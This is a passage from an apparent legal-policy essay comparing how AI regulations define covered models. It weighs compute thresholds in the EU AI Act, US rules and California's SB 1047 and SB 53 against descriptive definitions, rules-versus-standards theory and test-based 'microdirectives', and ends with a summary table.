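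Copying does not explain where the first number came from, or why some drafters chose a different one. The EU settled on 10^25 in December 2023, less than two months after the American order. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI companies, in force since January 2025, prohibits certain transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences. It requires notification of other transactions involving systems trained with more than 10^23. Its drafters used a lower number for the lighter duty, as Heim and Koessler's advice about crude measures would suggest. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that neither the EU nor the American regulators elaborated on why their thresholds differ.

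Laws that describe the systems they cover also spread by copying. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on "high-risk" systems that make "consequential decisions", much like Colorado's law, and the governor vetoed it. Utah and Texas also regulate particular uses. Legislators describe the use when the harm comes from how somebody uses a system, and they set a threshold on training operations when they fear what a model could do in anyone's hands. The drafters of the first frontier laws had a good reason to choose a number, which was timing, but later drafters mostly followed precedent.

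### A clear line, but which one?

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*'s online Digest, accept the case for a rule but reject the number legislators chose. They object that compute measures only one input among several. The total compute used in training also depends on the kind of data, the model's design and the training method. A model trained on images and sound may need more operations than one trained only on text, for reasons unrelated to danger. They conclude that such thresholds will always be over-inclusive and under-inclusive.

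The article's two claims are in tension. It lists benchmark results, revenue, users, uses and parameters as other ways to classify models, without recommending one. Benchmark results and user numbers become available late. Revenue gives no information about a particular model. Parameter counts have the same weakness as compute and track performance less closely. If a metric must be clear, known early and hard to manipulate, compute is probably the best option. The article therefore supports adding a second number better than it supports replacing the compute threshold. The EU's presumption about models with 10,000 business users is an example of a second number, since it can cover a small model that many companies rely on.

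*Legal Considerations* suggests that a frontier model could instead be defined as one whose abilities regulators do not yet understand, so models would leave the category as they became familiar. American law on toxic chemicals takes a similar approach. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the United States, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. Defining frontier models this way would stop the law from covering the original GPT-4, which stays above the European threshold long after better models have overtaken it. But nearly every model is new in some respect, so the regulator would still need a way to exclude a student's project. *Legal Considerations* expects that the regulator would have to use a proxy for unknown capabilities or decide model by model, which leads back to a number or a standard.

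Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995) makes the general case against rules. Sunstein, a legal scholar, grants that rules help people plan and keep officials in check. But he objects that they fit badly at the edges, become outdated as circumstances change, can be evaded by people with something to gain, and often hide discretion rather than remove it. All four problems have arisen with computing thresholds. R1 is an example of bad fit. Ordinary office machines overtook the supercomputer thresholds, and buyers could avoid them by linking small computers together. The European Commission exercised hidden discretion when it left a parent model's training out of the count, a seemingly arithmetical choice that determines whether the law reaches many distilled models.

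Sunstein would instead leave more to judgment in particular cases, with each decision guiding the next, as in the common law. This requires decided cases, but New York City's hiring law produced almost none, and outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has ever ruled on a rebuttal. With only about six developers, all anxious to settle quietly, a common law of frontier models could take decades to form. Sunstein's criticism of the thresholds is largely right, but his remedy doesn't suit this industry.

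### Whether cheap prediction ends the choice

Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology will make the choice between rules and standards obsolete. Rules are crude because lawmakers cannot foresee every situation, and standards are uncertain because people cannot foresee what a court will decide. If software can make these predictions well and at little expense, lawmakers need only state a goal, and a machine can turn it into a precise instruction for each person at the moment of acting. They call this instruction a microdirective and argue that it would make the law as flexible as a standard and as clear as a rule. Instead of a 65 mph limit or a duty to drive reasonably, a driver would see a speed calculated for her experience, the road and the current weather.

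Software can already give an AI model thousands of questions and tasks and score the answers. If such tests measured danger well, a legislature could write a law covering "models that could help cause mass casualties", and each developer could use the tests to find out whether it was covered.

Suppose automated tests cut the cost of adjudicating a case under a standard from $2 million to $200,000, the same as under a rule, while advice before training still costs $200,000. By the formula in the first section, the rule would then break even after about 22 cases instead of 11. This helps the standard, but the rule keeps its advantage in advice. Removing that advantage would require predicting a model's abilities before training, whereas evaluations measure them afterwards.

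Researchers can forecast a model's prediction error from its compute fairly well, using the scaling relationship in Pistillo and Villalobos. Forecasting whether a model will have a particular dangerous skill is much harder, as Wiener conceded when he defended SB 1047. In a sense, the compute threshold is already an easily made prediction of the kind Casey and Niblett had in mind, with a single input and a large error.

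Other conditions for microdirectives are also unmet. A developer can train a model to do worse on a test whose result would bring extra duties, whereas a driver cannot change the weather to get a higher speed limit. Lawmakers would also have to state their goal in a form that software can measure, and no benchmark measures the probability of a billion-dollar disaster. A microdirective must also reach the person it governs in time. Executive Order 14409 comes closest to the idea in practice, but its tests are classified.

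The idea works better for setting duties than for deciding which developers the law covers. A developer can test a model at intervals during training and add safeguards when it reaches a set level of ability. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to define such levels in their frameworks, and Newsom's proposals of November 2026 would have independent testers follow a model throughout training. The developer's duties would depend on each result, much as a driver's duty depends on the changing speed limit. But the law would still need to specify which developers must run the tests, using a criterion they can apply on the first day of training.

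### The cases side by side

The table groups the main cases by the form of their coverage test. Errors listed for laws that never took effect are labeled as predictions.

| Case | Form of coverage test | Who can update it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Description, narrowed by agency rule | The consumer department can revise its interpretation; the city council can change the wording | Unknown in number; 23 of the 26 firms that answered an enquiry said the law did not apply to them |
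| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Description | The legislature; the attorney general fills in details | None yet, as the law is not in force |
| Supercomputer export controls | Number | Commerce, after a waiting period for the notification level | Caught ordinary computers; missed clusters; overrated cheap processors |
| Executive Order 14110 | Interim number, with a description behind it | Commerce | None documented before the order ended |
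| EU AI Act | Number as a rebuttable presumption, plus a description | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Number too high for DeepSeek's V3 and R1; still includes the original GPT-4 |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Number and cost floor | A state agency for the number; the legislature for the floor | Predicted: would miss small dangerous models, and large ones as computing became cheaper |
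| California, SB 53 | Number; revenue decides the weight of the duties | The legislature, on a department's advice | Excludes R1 and possibly GPT-5 |
| New York and Illinois | Almost the same as SB 53 | Each legislature separately | Predicted: the same exclusions as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Number; revenue and spending decide the weight of the duties | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only | Predicted: the same exclusions, which officials could not correct |
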